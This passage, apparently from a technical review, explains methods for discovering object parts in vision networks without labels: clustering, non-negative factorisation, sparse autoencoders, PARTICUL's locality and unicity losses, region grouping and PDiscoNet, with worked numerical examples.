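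A few keypoints cannot show what most of the clusters respond to, so they had people label the vehicles much more densely, with 35 kinds of part for cars. The best visual concepts again beat the best channels, with a mean of 53 against 36. Most clusters responded to between one and three kinds of part. When a cluster responded to several, those parts often looked alike, such as the side and front windows. Other clusters responded to the background, such as the sky behind aeroplanes or the tracks under trains. There were at least four times as many clusters as labelled parts, partly because different clusters covered different areas of the same part. Many clusters worked from only one viewpoint. The method therefore typically produces a long list of fragments that somebody still has to sort and combine.

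### Factorising the feature vectors

Clustering assigns each feature vector to one pattern, but a vector from the border between a bird's head and body contains features of both. Matrix factorisation can represent such a vector as a sum of patterns. In *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018) applied non-negative matrix factorisation to the activations of a pre-trained network.

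The method stacks the feature vectors of all images into a matrix $A$, with one row per grid position and one column per channel. Ten images with a 14 by 14 grid and 512 channels give 1,960 rows and 512 columns. The user chooses the number of patterns $K$, and the method looks for two smaller matrices whose product is close to $A$:

$$\min_{S,\,C} \; \lVert A - SC \rVert_F^2 \quad \text{with all entries of } S \text{ and } C \text{ at least } 0$$

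The expression $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of all squared entries. $C$ has $K$ rows, and each row is a pattern, a list of 512 channel values. $S$ has $K$ columns, and each column shows how strongly one pattern is present at every grid position of every image. Cutting a column into pieces of 196 numbers and laying each piece out on the grid gives the part maps. (Collins and colleagues write $H$ and $W$ for $S$ and $C$.)

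Take two images with two grid positions each and a network with three channels:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 & 6 \\ 2 & 2 & 3 \\ 4 & 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first two rows of $A$ belong to image 1 and the last two to image 2. Suppose the first pattern, (2, 1, 0), is a head and the second, (0, 1, 3), is a leg. The first column of $S$ gives the head maps, (1, 0) for image 1 and (1, 2) for image 2. The second column gives the leg maps, (0, 2) and (1, 0). The third row of $A$ is the sum of the head and leg patterns, as might happen when a bird scratches its head. Channel 2 responds to both parts, so it would be a poor detector alone, but the factorisation divides its response between them.

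The method finds the two matrices by starting from random positive numbers and repeatedly multiplying each entry by a correction factor. If $C$ is known, the factor for each entry of $S$ is the matching entry of $AC^\top$ divided by that of $SCC^\top$. Suppose the current guess for the third row of $S$ is (2, 1), and the same row is (6, 11) in $AC^\top$ and (11, 12) in $SCC^\top$. The guess becomes 2 × 6/11 = 1.09 and 1 × 11/12 = 0.92, then 1.03 and 0.98 after another step, and approaches the correct (1, 1). The correction factors are never negative, so no entry can become negative.

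Forbidding negative entries helps because it stops patterns from cancelling each other. Principal component analysis (PCA) solves the same problem with negative entries allowed, but requires the patterns to be perpendicular. On the matrix above it also reproduces $A$ exactly, with the patterns (0.34, 0.45, 0.83) and (0.84, 0.26, −0.48). The first is a blend of head and leg, and the second is roughly head minus leg. To describe the pure head in row 1, PCA needs 1.12 of the first pattern and 1.93 of the second. In channel 3 these contribute 0.93 and −0.93, which cancel to 0. Neither pattern is a part, because each needs the other to cancel contributions that do not belong. When negative entries are forbidden, a pattern that includes leg channels cannot help to describe a pure head, because nothing can remove the leg. This favours patterns that are present or absent as a whole, as parts are.

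Non-negativity does not guarantee a unique solution. The example has only one, apart from the order and scale of the patterns, because some positions show a head alone or a leg alone. If every position mixed the two, other pairs of patterns would fit equally well, and the random start would determine which pair the algorithm found. This is a risk for parts that always appear together at the resolution of the grid.

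Collins and colleagues applied the method to small sets of photographs of the same subject. In photographs of a gymnast, a single pattern covered most of the body. Two patterns separated the midsection from the limbs, three separated the arms from the legs, and a fourth picked out the beam. With five photographs of the Taj Mahal, the method separated parts of the building, although the network had no class for it. The cow heads it found overlapped the annotated heads about as well as those found by a fully supervised method.

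The typical failure is a pattern that marks part of the scene instead of the object, which can happen even when the method extracts only one pattern. When it extracted four from photographs of motorbikes, one marked the people who appear in 60% of the pictures. The method also ignores the grid positions of the rows of $A$, so shuffling the positions would not change the patterns, and a head pattern need not be confined to one compact region. The maps are as coarse as the grid, and a pattern that reliably located aeroplane wheels still matched their outlines poorly.

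*Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) explains that k-means is a special case of this factorisation, in which each row of $S$ has a single 1 that marks the cluster and zeros elsewhere. The review cites a comparison in which non-negative factorisation found more interpretable patterns than either k-means or PCA.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that also writes each feature vector as a sum of patterns, but it learns many more patterns than there are channels. The reason for wanting so many is the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have channels by giving each feature its own direction. A single channel then responds to several unrelated things. For a feature vector $f$, the autoencoder computes

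$$z = \max(0,\; W_e f + b_e), \qquad \hat f = W_d z + b_d$$

and training minimises $\lVert f - \hat f \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$. The first term makes the reconstruction $\hat f$ accurate. The second keeps most entries of $z$ at zero, so that only a few patterns describe any one vector. Each entry of $z$ is a weighted sum of channels with a threshold, so it can serve as a part detector. Some versions, known as TopK, drop the second term and simply keep the largest entries.

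In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder to ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network fine-tuned to distinguish 70 families of aircraft. The network's last stage outputs a 7 by 7 grid of feature vectors, each with 768 channels. The autoencoder learned 8,192 directions from these vectors and reproduced 99.8% of their variance on test images. Sharma ranked the directions by their strongest responses, inspected the top 100 and chose eight for closer study, including ones that responded to landing gear, fuselage windows and the struts between a biplane's wings.

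None of the eight directions responded to only one part. The landing gear direction also responded to engines, and all 50 of its strongest responses came from Boeing 737s. Two directions responded to fuselage windows, one on airliners and the other on business jets. Directions this specific may be useful for telling aircraft apart, but part discovery usually needs one detector that finds windows on any aircraft. Because Sharma selected the eight by hand, they can't be used to estimate how many of the 8,192 resemble parts. Switching off any one of the eight never changed the classifier's answer.

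Most other work on vision models uses transformers, which are not convolutional. A transformer cuts the image into patches and lets each patch draw information from all the others. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) studied both kinds of network in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, training autoencoders on the transformers DINOv2 and CLIP and on a convolutional ResNet. On ImageNet, a classifier that used the autoencoder's output instead of the original features was slightly more accurate for the transformers but less accurate for the ResNet (78.3%, compared with 80.1%). They suspect that the ResNet's features are too specialised because it was trained only on ImageNet. They used one vector per image, so their results do not show whether the directions locate parts.

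Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared directions with the attributes that people marked in CUB-200-2011, such as a striped belly. They used two transformers, CLIP and DINOv2, again with one vector per image. For each attribute, they looked for up to three directions that together were active on the right images. Sets of directions matched the attributes better than single directions did, so an attribute is often spread over several.

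A direction can match an attribute just because the two tend to occur together. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to change one attribute of a bird, for example from a plain breast to a spotted one, and checked whether the matching directions switched on or off. With TopK autoencoders trained on CLIP's features for the bird images, the match with the annotations kept improving up to 2,048 directions, but the response to the edits peaked at a much smaller number and then fell sharply. They recommend moderate dictionary sizes. They also tested existing measures of interpretability on an autoencoder with random weights. It scored almost the same as trained autoencoders on one measure and higher on another.

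Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, reached a similarly critical result for three transformers, DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP. Their autoencoders worked on individual patches and reconstructed between 89% and 99% of the variance. To measure interpretability, they used one program to caption the patches and a language model to infer from the captions what a direction responds to. The model then predicted the direction's activations on further images. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations never exceeded 0.43, and most of the measures they compared did not correlate strongly with each other. Captions lose detail, which may explain some of the low scores. In a small survey, the automatic score agreed with people's scores, with a correlation of 0.62, but the survey covered only two directions and the confidence interval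 ran from 0.13 to 0.87.

Even a clean map from a transformer can be misleading, because a direction can fire in one part of an image in response to something in another. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found a direction in CLIP that fired most strongly on an empty patch of floor because of spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. In one late layer, about 14 of the 100 directions they inspected had this kind of mismatch. The problem is probably smaller in a convolutional network, where a feature vector mostly describes what is near its position.

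### Choosing a method and its settings

| Method | Layer used | Number of patterns | What can vary between runs | What comes back besides parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel grouping | Late convolutional layer | Set in advance, at most one per channel | Start of k-means | Groups of leftover channels |
| Unsupervised Part Mining | Last convolutional layer and the pooling step after it | 4 per image | Starts of both clusterings | Arbitrary divisions of the object |
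| Visual concepts | Usually the fourth pooling step | 176 to 257 per object class | Sample of vectors and start of k-means | Background, look-alike parts, fragments |
| Deep Feature Factorization | Last convolutional layer | Usually 3 to 5 | Random start | Whole objects, background, people |
| Sparse autoencoder on aircraft | Last stage | 8,192 | Random start, training settings | Mixtures of parts, patterns of one aircraft family |

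The best layer for finding a part depends on the part's size. In the visual concept experiments, the fifth pooling layer worked better for windscreens and the fourth for wheels, while the third covered too small an area for most parts. For factorisation, Collins and colleagues found clear differences between blocks of layers in VGG19, but no strict order within a block. The VGG networks gave similar results, and a ResNet-101 did distinctly worse. Factorisation needs activations without negative values. If a layer produces negative values, they can be set to zero first, as *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024) does, but this discards whatever they encoded.

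None of the methods determines how many parts an object has. The number of patterns sets the level of detail, and a larger number may divide the object into pieces smaller than the parts people would name. With three patterns for motorbikes, factorisation produced separate patterns for the top and the bottom of the wheels. It matched the available annotations best with three to five patterns, partly because the annotations were coarse. Someone looking for small parts should therefore start with more patterns than expected and merge those whose maps overlap.

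All five methods can give different results when run again, and sparse autoencoders are the worst affected. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) reports that small changes in sparsity, size or starting values can produce very different directions with a similar reconstruction error. Low error is therefore not evidence that the directions are right. A simple check for any of the methods is to run it several times from different starts, pair up the patterns whose maps agree on the same images, and distrust those that appear only once. Background patterns also pass this check, because sky and grass recur as reliably as wings do, so a person still has to look at the maps.

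For a few hundred photographs of one kind of object, factorisation is the easiest place to start. It needs no labels or bounding boxes and works with very few images. It took less than a millisecond per image on a graphics card from around 2017. Visual concepts are better when the parts are small and someone has time to sort a couple of hundred clusters. A sparse autoencoder needs far more data. Sharma trained one on about 8,000 images, which gave 392,000 feature vectors, or only 48 for each direction it had to learn.

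## Training part detectors on a frozen network

Clustering and factorisation look for patterns that recur among feature vectors, and a person then has to find out which patterns are parts. Another approach is to specify in advance what good part maps look like and train detectors to produce them. Each map should have its high values close together, and detectors for different parts should have their high values in different places. In PARTICUL (Part Identification with Confidence measure using Unsupervised Learning), Xu-Darme and colleagues wrote these two requirements as a loss and trained a handful of detectors to minimise it, keeping the backbone frozen. The method needs photographs of a single macro-category, but no class labels, part annotations or bounding boxes.

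### From channel weights to a part map

Each detector is a 1 × 1 convolution, a weighted sum of the channels at every grid position. Detector $i$ has weights $k^{(i)}$, and its score at row $h$ and column $w$ is $s^{(i)}_{h,w}$. Only the weights are trainable, so $p$ detectors on $D$ channels have $p \times D$ weights to learn, or 3,072 for six detectors on VGG19.

A detector's weights can be negative, so it can subtract one channel from another. If one channel fires on heads and feet and a second fires only on feet, weights of 1 and −1 cancel the response to feet and keep the response to heads. A cluster centre that averages non-negative feature vectors has no negative entries, so it cannot do this.

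A softmax over the 196 grid positions then turns the scores into the part map:

$$P^{(i)}_{h,w} = \frac{e^{s^{(i)}_{h,w}}}{\sum_{h',w'} e^{s^{(i)}_{h',w'}}}$$

The values of the map are positive and add up to 1, so each detector distributes a fixed amount of activation over the photograph. Larger differences between the scores concentrate this activation in fewer positions. If the position of the sparrow's head scores 3 more than each of the other 195 positions, it receives 9% of the activation. With a lead of 6 it receives 67%, and with a lead of 12 more than 99%. Doubling all the weights of a detector doubles every lead, so training can sharpen a map just by making the weights larger.

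### Rewarding a compact map

The locality term rewards each detector for concentrating its activation in one small area. Let $G^{(i)}_{h,w}(x)$ be the sum of the part map over the 3 × 3 block of positions centred on row $h$ and column $w$ in image $x$. For $n$ training images the term is

$$\mathcal{L}_l = -\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\max_{h,w}\, G^{(i)}_{h,w}(x)$$

The term ranges from about −0.05, when a map spreads its activation evenly and each block holds 9/196 of it, to −1, when one block holds all of it.

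A block covers 48 by 48 pixels of the photograph. Suppose the sparrow's head lies across two neighbouring positions with equal scores, so that each receives half of the activation. If the loss rewarded only the highest position, the detector would score 0.5, and training would exaggerate any small difference between the two feature vectors. Xu-Darme and colleagues therefore use the sum over the block, which is already 1, so both positions can stay active.

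The term never compares one photograph with another, and yet the detectors settle on parts that recur. They do so because all images share the same weights. Write $B$ for the highest block sum of one detector in one image. Its derivative with respect to the weights is

$$\frac{\partial B}{\partial k^{(i)}} = B\,(1-B)\,\left(\bar F_{\text{in}} - \bar F_{\text{out}}\right)$$

where $\bar F_{\text{in}}$ is the average feature vector inside the block and $\bar F_{\text{out}}$ the average outside it, both weighted by the part map. Each image thus pulls the weights towards the features in its own best block and away from the rest of the picture. Blocks that contain a leaf in one photograph and a fence in another pull in different directions and largely cancel out, while blocks that contain heads pull the same way. As the head features gain weight, more images have their best block on the head.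 The factor $B(1-B)$ is close to zero once $B$ is close to 1, so images in which the detector has already settled have little further influence.

A low locality loss does not prove that a detector has found a part. Almost any set of weights will produce a single highest position in each image, and if the weights are large enough, nearly all the activation will go there. A detector for a part can reach a low loss with moderate weights, because parts stand out by a wide margin in many images. But only a weak decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, keeps them from growing large. Anyone who runs the method therefore has to check where the detectors point, whatever the final loss.

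### Keeping detectors apart

The locality term alone does not prevent all the detectors from converging on the easiest part. When Xu-Darme and colleagues trained detectors with only this term on CUB-200-2011, all of them converged on the bird's head. On Stanford Cars, where the photographs contain more varied distinctive patterns, the number of different detectors depended on their random starting weights.

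The unicity term penalises crowding. It adds up the maps of all detectors and charges for any excess over 1 at the most crowded position of each image:

$$\mathcal{L}_u = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\max\left(\max_{h,w}\sum_{i=1}^{p}P^{(i)}_{h,w}(x) - 1,\; 0\right), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_l + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_u$$

Six flat maps add up to only 0.03 at each position, so the term is zero until several detectors begin to concentrate on the same position. If all $p$ detectors concentrate entirely on one position, the term reaches $p-1$. Xu-Darme and colleagues set the term's weight, $\lambda$, to 0.2.

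The table shows the effect of this weight with two detectors. It assumes that they behave the same way in every image and that the head is easy enough to give a locality of 1, meaning that all the activation falls in one block.

| Position of the two detectors | Locality term | Unicity term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on the same position of the head | −1 | 1 | −0.8 |
| One on the head, one on the tail with locality 0.5 | −0.75 | 0 | −0.75 |
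| One on the head, one on the tail with locality 0.8 | −0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |
| On two neighbouring positions of the head | −1 | 0 | −1 |

If one detector moves to a harder part with locality $x$, the loss is $-(1+x)/2$, which is lower than −0.8 only if $x$ exceeds 0.6. If the detector's locality on the tail is below 0.6, moving there would raise the loss, so both detectors stay on the head. The arrangement in the last row has the lowest loss, although it finds only one part.

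Training also has to move between arrangements in small steps. If one of the two detectors on the shared head position shifts a fraction $q$ of its activation to the distant tail, its best block is still the one on the head up to $q = 0.5$. Over that range the loss is $-0.8 + 0.3q$, so it rises to −0.65 before it can fall. If the detector instead shifts the same fraction to the next position on the head, its locality stays at 1 and the loss falls steadily, as $-0.8 - 0.2q$. Two detectors on the same head position are therefore more likely to move one position apart than to become a head detector and a tail detector.

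The pressure to leave is stronger with more detectors, because the formula averages the locality term over detectors but not the unicity term. Leaving the most crowded position lowers the loss if $x$ exceeds $1 - p\lambda$. For $\lambda = 0.2$, this threshold is 0.6 with two detectors, 0.2 with four and below zero with six, so with six detectors, leaving lowers the loss even if the detector can barely locate the new part. Sliding to a neighbouring position still lowers the loss faster.

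This averaging matters when reimplementing the method because it affects the weight of unicity relative to locality. *Contextualised Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pattern Identification* (Xu-Darme, Girard-Satabin et al., 2023) extends PARTICUL to a method called CODE, which trains separate detectors for each class. CODE sums the detectors' locality terms without dividing by $p$ and sets the unicity weight to 1. PARTICUL's unicity weight of 0.2 is equivalent to $0.2p$ when locality is summed, or 0.8 for four detectors and 1.2 for six, so the two methods weight unicity about equally relative to locality. Using 0.2 in the summed version would make the unicity term four to six times too weak for those numbers of detectors.

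Zheng and colleagues had already used a similar pair of terms to train MA-CNN after its channel grouping. Their compactness term multiplies each map value by its squared distance from the peak, so stray activation ten positions away adds a hundred times as much to the loss as the same activation one position away. PARTICUL treats all activation outside the best block alike. Their diversity term compares the maps position by position, as PARTICUL's unicity term does. PARTICUL's main simplification is dropping the initial channel grouping and the later training of the backbone.

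### Running the training

Xu-Darme and colleagues used VGG19 with batch normalisation, a variant that rescales the activations between layers. They trained the detectors for 30 epochs (passes through the training images) with RMSprop, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. The learning rate was $5 \times 10^{-4}$ and the decay $10^{-5}$. They chose the values that gave the lowest loss in cross-validation on the training images, so tuning also needed no part annotations.

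Training the detectors takes little computation. Six detectors have 3,072 weights, while the convolutional layers of VGG19 have about 20 million. Because the convolutional weights are frozen, one can compute the feature maps once and store them, unless the training uses random crops or other changes to the images. The feature maps for the 5,994 training images of CUB-200-2011 take up about 2.4 gigabytes.

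*Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery* (2026) objects that unsupervised part discovery requires resource-intensive training for each dataset, and instead clusters features of image regions from a frozen DINO network without training. PARTICUL needs little training, but it does need it for each new kind of object, since detectors trained on birds are of no use for cars.

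The settings seem to transfer to other backbones. *Interpretable Out-Of-Distribution Detection Using Pattern Identification* reused the same losses and learning parameters with four or six detectors on a ResNet50, with images of 448 by 448 pixels for birds and cars. Those experiments tested how well the detectors recognise unfamiliar images, not whether they had found the right parts. A footnote in the PARTICUL paper describes the method as "patent pending", which is relevant to companies.

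### Choosing the number of parts

The user has to set the number of detectors $p$ in advance. To help with the choice, Xu-Darme and colleagues measure how much the part maps overlap after training:

$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\frac{1}{p}\sum_{h,w}\max_{i}\, P^{(i)}_{h,w}(x)$$

At each grid position, the formula keeps only the highest value among the $p$ detectors. $E$ is therefore 1 if no two maps overlap, because all the activation is kept, and $1/p$ if all the maps are identical, because only one map's activation is kept. The bird detectors scored about $1/p$ without the unicity term, while six bird detectors trained with it scored 0.87, compared with a minimum of about 0.17 for six detectors.

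Xu-Darme and colleagues also used the measure $E$ to choose $\lambda$. They could not use the loss to compare values of $\lambda$, since changing $\lambda$ changes the loss. They chose 0.2 because it gave the highest $E$ on both datasets for every number of parts they tried.

On both datasets $E$ falls as $p$ grows, because distinct parts become harder to find. An additional detector can still be useful when this average falls, so it helps to look at $pE$ as well, which is roughly the number of detectors that would remain if the overlap were removed. For six bird detectors, $pE$ is 5.2. If a seventh lowered $E$ to 0.77, $pE$ would rise only to 5.4, so the seventh detector would mostly repeat what the others cover.

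Adding detectors can also make the existing ones worse. When Xu-Darme and colleagues used six detectors per class in CODE instead of four, the results did not consistently improve. They explain that the unicity constraint becomes harder to satisfy, which eventually harms locality. The number of parts needed depends on the use, and for classifying birds the benefit had levelled off at eight.

### Several detectors on one part

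The unicity term and the measure $E$ are both computed position by position, so neither takes into account whether two neighbouring positions belong to the same head. Two detectors side by side on the head incur no penalty and have the ideal $E$ of 1. The unicity penalty can be zero even for detectors with identical maps. If two detectors each put half of their activation on the same two neighbouring positions, the sum at each position is exactly 1 and there is no penalty, but $E$ falls to 0.5, which indicates the overlap.

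Xu-Darme and colleagues acknowledge some apparent redundancy around the bird's head, but argue that the value of 0.87 shows that each detector focuses on a different location of the feature map, which gives a richer representation of the bird. The measure supports the claim about locations, but it does not show that the detectors find different parts. Neighbouring locations have largely overlapping receptive fields, so they draw on nearly the same area of the photograph.

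Whether this redundancy is a fault depends on the purpose. Having one detector near the beak and another near the crown may help to separate two sparrow species. The same detectors would be wasteful for checking that a bird is complete if they left the wings and tail uncovered. Xu-Darme and colleagues found redundant parts again in their work on CODE and proposed, as future work, to identify and prune them automatically during training.

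After training, one can measure the distance between the peaks of every pair of detectors across the images. If two peaks are nearly always within a position or two of each other, one can treat the two detectors as one. A stricter training term would apply the limit of 1 to the sum over each 3 × 3 block instead of to each position. Sharp peaks would then have to lie at least three positions, or 48 pixels, apart vertically or horizontally. But a bird far from the camera may cover only a few positions, and the stricter term would push some detectors onto the background.

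### When the part is hidden

The softmax makes every part map add up to 1, so a detector marks some location even if its part is not in the picture. Suppose a leg detector gives the legs a score of 12 and every other position a score of 4. In a second photograph the legs are hidden behind a log, and the detector gives a twig a score of 7 and every other position −1. The top score is 8 above the rest in both photographs, so both maps have 94% of their activation at the peak. The softmax has removed the lower score, which was the only sign that the legs were missing. Xu-Darme and colleagues therefore base their confidence score on the highest value before the softmax.

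Hidden parts also affect training. The legs are annotated as hidden in more than a sixth of the photographs in CUB-200-2011, although some of these annotations are wrong. The locality term still rewards the leg detector for responding to a compact area in these photographs. The effects mostly cancel out if the areas are haphazard, but if the legs are regularly hidden in the same way, as on swimming birds, the detector could learn to respond to the waterline as well as to legs.

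The softmax can also run across patterns instead of positions. *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) does this at each position of a feature map from DINOv2, a frozen transformer. It learns 1,024 patterns without labels, selects at most 16 of them for each image and assigns each position to the selected pattern that fits it best. Two patterns can therefore never share a position, and a part can be absent from an image because unselected patterns get no positions.

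This arrangement has its own drawbacks. Every position must go to some pattern, even those on leaves and sky, and neighbouring positions on a head can still go to different patterns. Training is also more complicated, because the method learns a small transformer that predicts the backbone's summary of the whole image from the selected patterns. On PartImageNet, Pardyl and colleagues' method ranked first on most measures of part quality among the compared methods that learn without labels. They compared it mainly with sparse autoencoders and models that classify by comparing patches with learned examples, so the results do not show which softmax would work better on a convolutional network.

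### Attaching names to the detectors

Once the detectors are trained, a person names each one by looking at pictures of what it responds to. Xu-Darme and colleagues made these pictures with SmoothGrad, which averages pixel gradients over several noisy copies of a photograph. They then removed the small values, leaving a highlighted area for each detector. Simon and colleagues had also used pixel gradients, but for single channels.

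Enlarging the 14 by 14 part map to the size of the photograph can lead to wrong names, although it would be easier. In *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues tested enlarged maps on two classifiers that explain their decisions by matching image patches to stored examples. They blackened up to 2% of the pixels, starting with those that a visualisation marked as most important, and measured how much of the matching score remained. If the visualisation is good, removing these pixels makes the score collapse.

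| Visualisation of test images, ProtoTree classifier on CUB-200-2011 | Average share of the score that remains | Patches that appear to show background |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged map | 95% | 51.9% |
| SmoothGrad, multiplied by the pixel values | 82% | 14.5% |
| Prototype Relevance Propagation | 65% | 0.5% |
| Random pixels | 98% | not reported |

On this classifier, the enlarged map was hardly better than random pixels. It made half of the patches look as though they came from the background, when most of them depended on the bird. Prototype Relevance Propagation, which traces a score back through the network layer by layer, did best, and SmoothGrad came in between. The differences were smaller for the other classifier, ProtoPNet, on images cropped to the birds' bounding boxes. Both classifiers had trained their own feature extractors, so the exact figures do not apply to PARTICUL, but a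 detector that seems to respond to branches is worth checking with a better visualisation before discarding it.

As with single channels, the images with the strongest responses make a detector look more reliable than it is. In CODE, Xu-Darme and colleagues give a fairer impression by illustrating each detector with the training image whose highest score is closest to the detector's average. If others will rely on a detector's name, it is better still to look at a few dozen random images, including some with low scores, because these may show that a "leg" detector also responds to twigs.

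The pictures let us name the position a detector finds, but not the area it covers. Xu-Darme and colleagues report that their detectors are relatively insensitive to the scale of the part. However, the locality term does not reward activation outside one 3 × 3 block, so training does not push a detector to cover the whole head in a close-up where the head is 150 pixels wide.

### What fine-tuning the backbone added

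Fine-tuning the backbone with the class labels improved the results only marginally, and Xu-Darme and colleagues conclude that the detectors can be added to an existing network without changing it. This comparison used the measure $E$, so it shows that the maps overlapped about as little with either backbone, but not whether fine-tuning made the detectors follow their parts more reliably. Birds and cars are also favourable cases for a frozen backbone, since ImageNet contains many classes of both. For objects absent from the backbone's training data, such as components on a circuit board, fewer of its channels may be useful to the detectors, and fine-tuning could matter more.

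## Training the network itself so that parts emerge

Xu-Darme and colleagues fitted their detectors to the features of a frozen backbone. Other researchers train the features and the parts together, so that the network can develop channels for parts that the pre-trained features represent poorly. However, a trainable network can minimize the losses on the part maps without finding any parts, for example by producing the same compact maps for every image. To prevent this, the methods add a second task that depends on the image's content. Some have the network predict the class, and others have it reconstruct the image or its features.

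### Region grouping and how often a part appears

Huang and Li (2020), in *Interpretable and Accurate Fine-grained Recognition via Region Grouping*, trained a convolutional network (ResNet-101) using class labels but no masks. A layer near the end compares the feature vector at each grid position with a list of learned part vectors. It then divides the position among the parts, giving the largest share to the part with the closest vector. The network averages the features of each part, weights the parts by their estimated importance and predicts the class.

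Class labels alone do not stop one part from covering the whole picture, so Huang and Li assume in advance how often each part appears. They measure a part's occurrence in an image by the highest value of its slightly blurred map. They expect the occurrences to follow a U-shaped distribution, with nearly all values close to 0 (absent) or 1 (present). For a batch of $N$ images, the loss for one part is

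$$\mathcal{L}_W = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\log(t_{(n)}+\epsilon)-\log(q_n+\epsilon)\right|$$

where $t_{(n)}$ is the $n$-th smallest occurrence in the batch, $q_n$ is the value expected at that rank and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Suppose the part should be present in two thirds of the images. In a batch of six, the expected values are then about 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The loss pushes the two lowest occurrences down and the other four up, whichever images they come from. The logarithm helps parts that have almost vanished, because the softmax alone would give them hardly any gradient.

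The assumed rate at which parts appear has to be roughly right. For birds and faces, Huang and Li chose a distribution with an average of 99.9%. But many of the bird photographs do not show the legs, and in those the loss pushes a leg part to respond to something else. For iNaturalist, which covers 5,089 species from plants to mammals, they assumed a rate of two thirds. They found many failures there and suspect that a single distribution cannot describe all the parts.

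On face photographs labelled with attributes such as "smiling", removing the loss raised the error in locating facial landmarks from 8.4% to 12.3% of the distance between the eyes. Classification accuracy fell only from 91.5% to 91.3%, so a classifier can be accurate even when it locates parts poorly.

Region grouping also has no entry for the background, so some parts have to cover leaves and sky. The importance weights can then keep the classifier from using these parts. In the bird photographs that van der Klis and colleagues inspected, only two or three parts received noticeable weight, whether the network had 4 parts or 16.

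### PDiscoNet: from part maps to a class

PDiscoNet, the method of van der Klis and colleagues, also trains a ResNet-101 on class labels alone, but it adds a background entry and replaces the assumed distribution with a weaker requirement. Each of the $K$ parts has a prototype $p_k$, a learned reference vector, and prototype $K+1$ stands for the background. The share of part $k$ in the feature vector $f_{h,w}$ is

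$$a^k_{h,w} = \frac{e^{-\lVert f_{h,w}-p_k\rVert^2}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K+1} e^{-\lVert f_{h,w}-p_l\rVert^2}}$$

If a feature vector has a squared distance of 1 from the head prototype, 3 from the wing prototype and 4 from the background prototype, its shares are 84% head, 11% wing and 4% background. As in DisParQ, this softmax runs across parts instead of positions, so the map of a hidden part can be close to zero everywhere.

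On a grid of $H$ by $W$ positions, each part then gets a part vector:

$$v_k = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w} a^k_{h,w}\, f_{h,w}$$

The sum is divided by the number of grid positions, not by the total of the part map, so an absent part's vector is close to zero and contributes almost nothing to the class scores. Region grouping scales every part's features to length 1, so its importance weights have to discount absent parts.

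The simplest classifier would multiply every part vector by the same weight matrix $W_{\text{class}}$ and average the results. But the shares at each position add up to 1, so the average would be

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} W_{\text{class}}\, v_k = \frac{1}{K\,HW}\, W_{\text{class}} \sum_{h,w}\left(1-a^{K+1}_{h,w}\right) f_{h,w}$$

The right-hand side contains only the background map. The class scores would be the same however the network divided the bird into parts, and a wing assigned to the head part would cost nothing. PDiscoNet breaks this symmetry with a modulation vector $m_k$ for each part, which multiplies the part vector entry by entry before classification:

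$$s_k = W_{\text{class}}\,(m_k \odot v_k)$$

The class scores are the average of the $s_k$. A wing feature assigned to the head part is multiplied by the wrong modulation vector. A separate classifier for each part would have the same effect, but with 200 bird species it would need 200 times as many weights per part.

A bird's head is often enough to identify the species, so the network can often classify birds without learning informative vectors for the other parts. Part dropout removes whole part vectors at random during training, so the network regularly has to classify birds without the head vector.

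### The four losses on the parts

Even with these measures, a network can achieve a low classification loss with part maps that no person would recognise as parts. PDiscoNet adds four losses, each meant to prevent a different failure.

The concentration loss keeps a part from scattering over the picture. It averages the vertical and horizontal variance of the part maps:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{conc}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\left(\sigma_v^2(A^k)+\sigma_h^2(A^k)\right)$$

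Here $A^k$ is the whole map of part $k$. Van der Klis and colleagues give this loss a weight of 1,000 because its values are small, and give the other three losses a weight of 1.

The orthogonality loss prevents several parts from describing the same thing. It adds up the cosine similarity of all pairs of part vectors:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}} = \sum_k\sum_{l\neq k}\frac{v_k\cdot v_l}{\lVert v_k\rVert\,\lVert v_l\rVert}$$

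Unlike PARTICUL's unicity term, this loss compares features instead of positions, so it would penalize two detectors side by side on the head. A ResNet's feature vectors contain no negative values, so the loss reaches zero only if no two parts share an active channel. Such features are unlikely in a frozen backbone, but training the backbone can produce them.

The equivariance loss guards against parts that depend on the position or orientation of the object, such as a "head" that is really the top of the picture. The method shifts, rotates or scales the image by a random transformation $T$, computes the part maps again, reverses the transformation on the maps and compares them with the originals:

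$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{equiv}} = 1-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k\frac{\left\langle A^k(x),\,T^{-1}(A^k(T(x)))\right\rangle}{\lVert A^k(x)\rVert\,\lVert A^k(T(x))\rVert}$$

The angle brackets stand for the sum of the products of matching entries. The paper prints the norm of these products instead. If this is a Euclidean norm, a map spread evenly over $n$ positions would have a similarity of only $1/\sqrt{n}$, even if it followed the object perfectly. A reimplementation should use the sum, which gives the cosine distance that van der Klis and colleagues describe.

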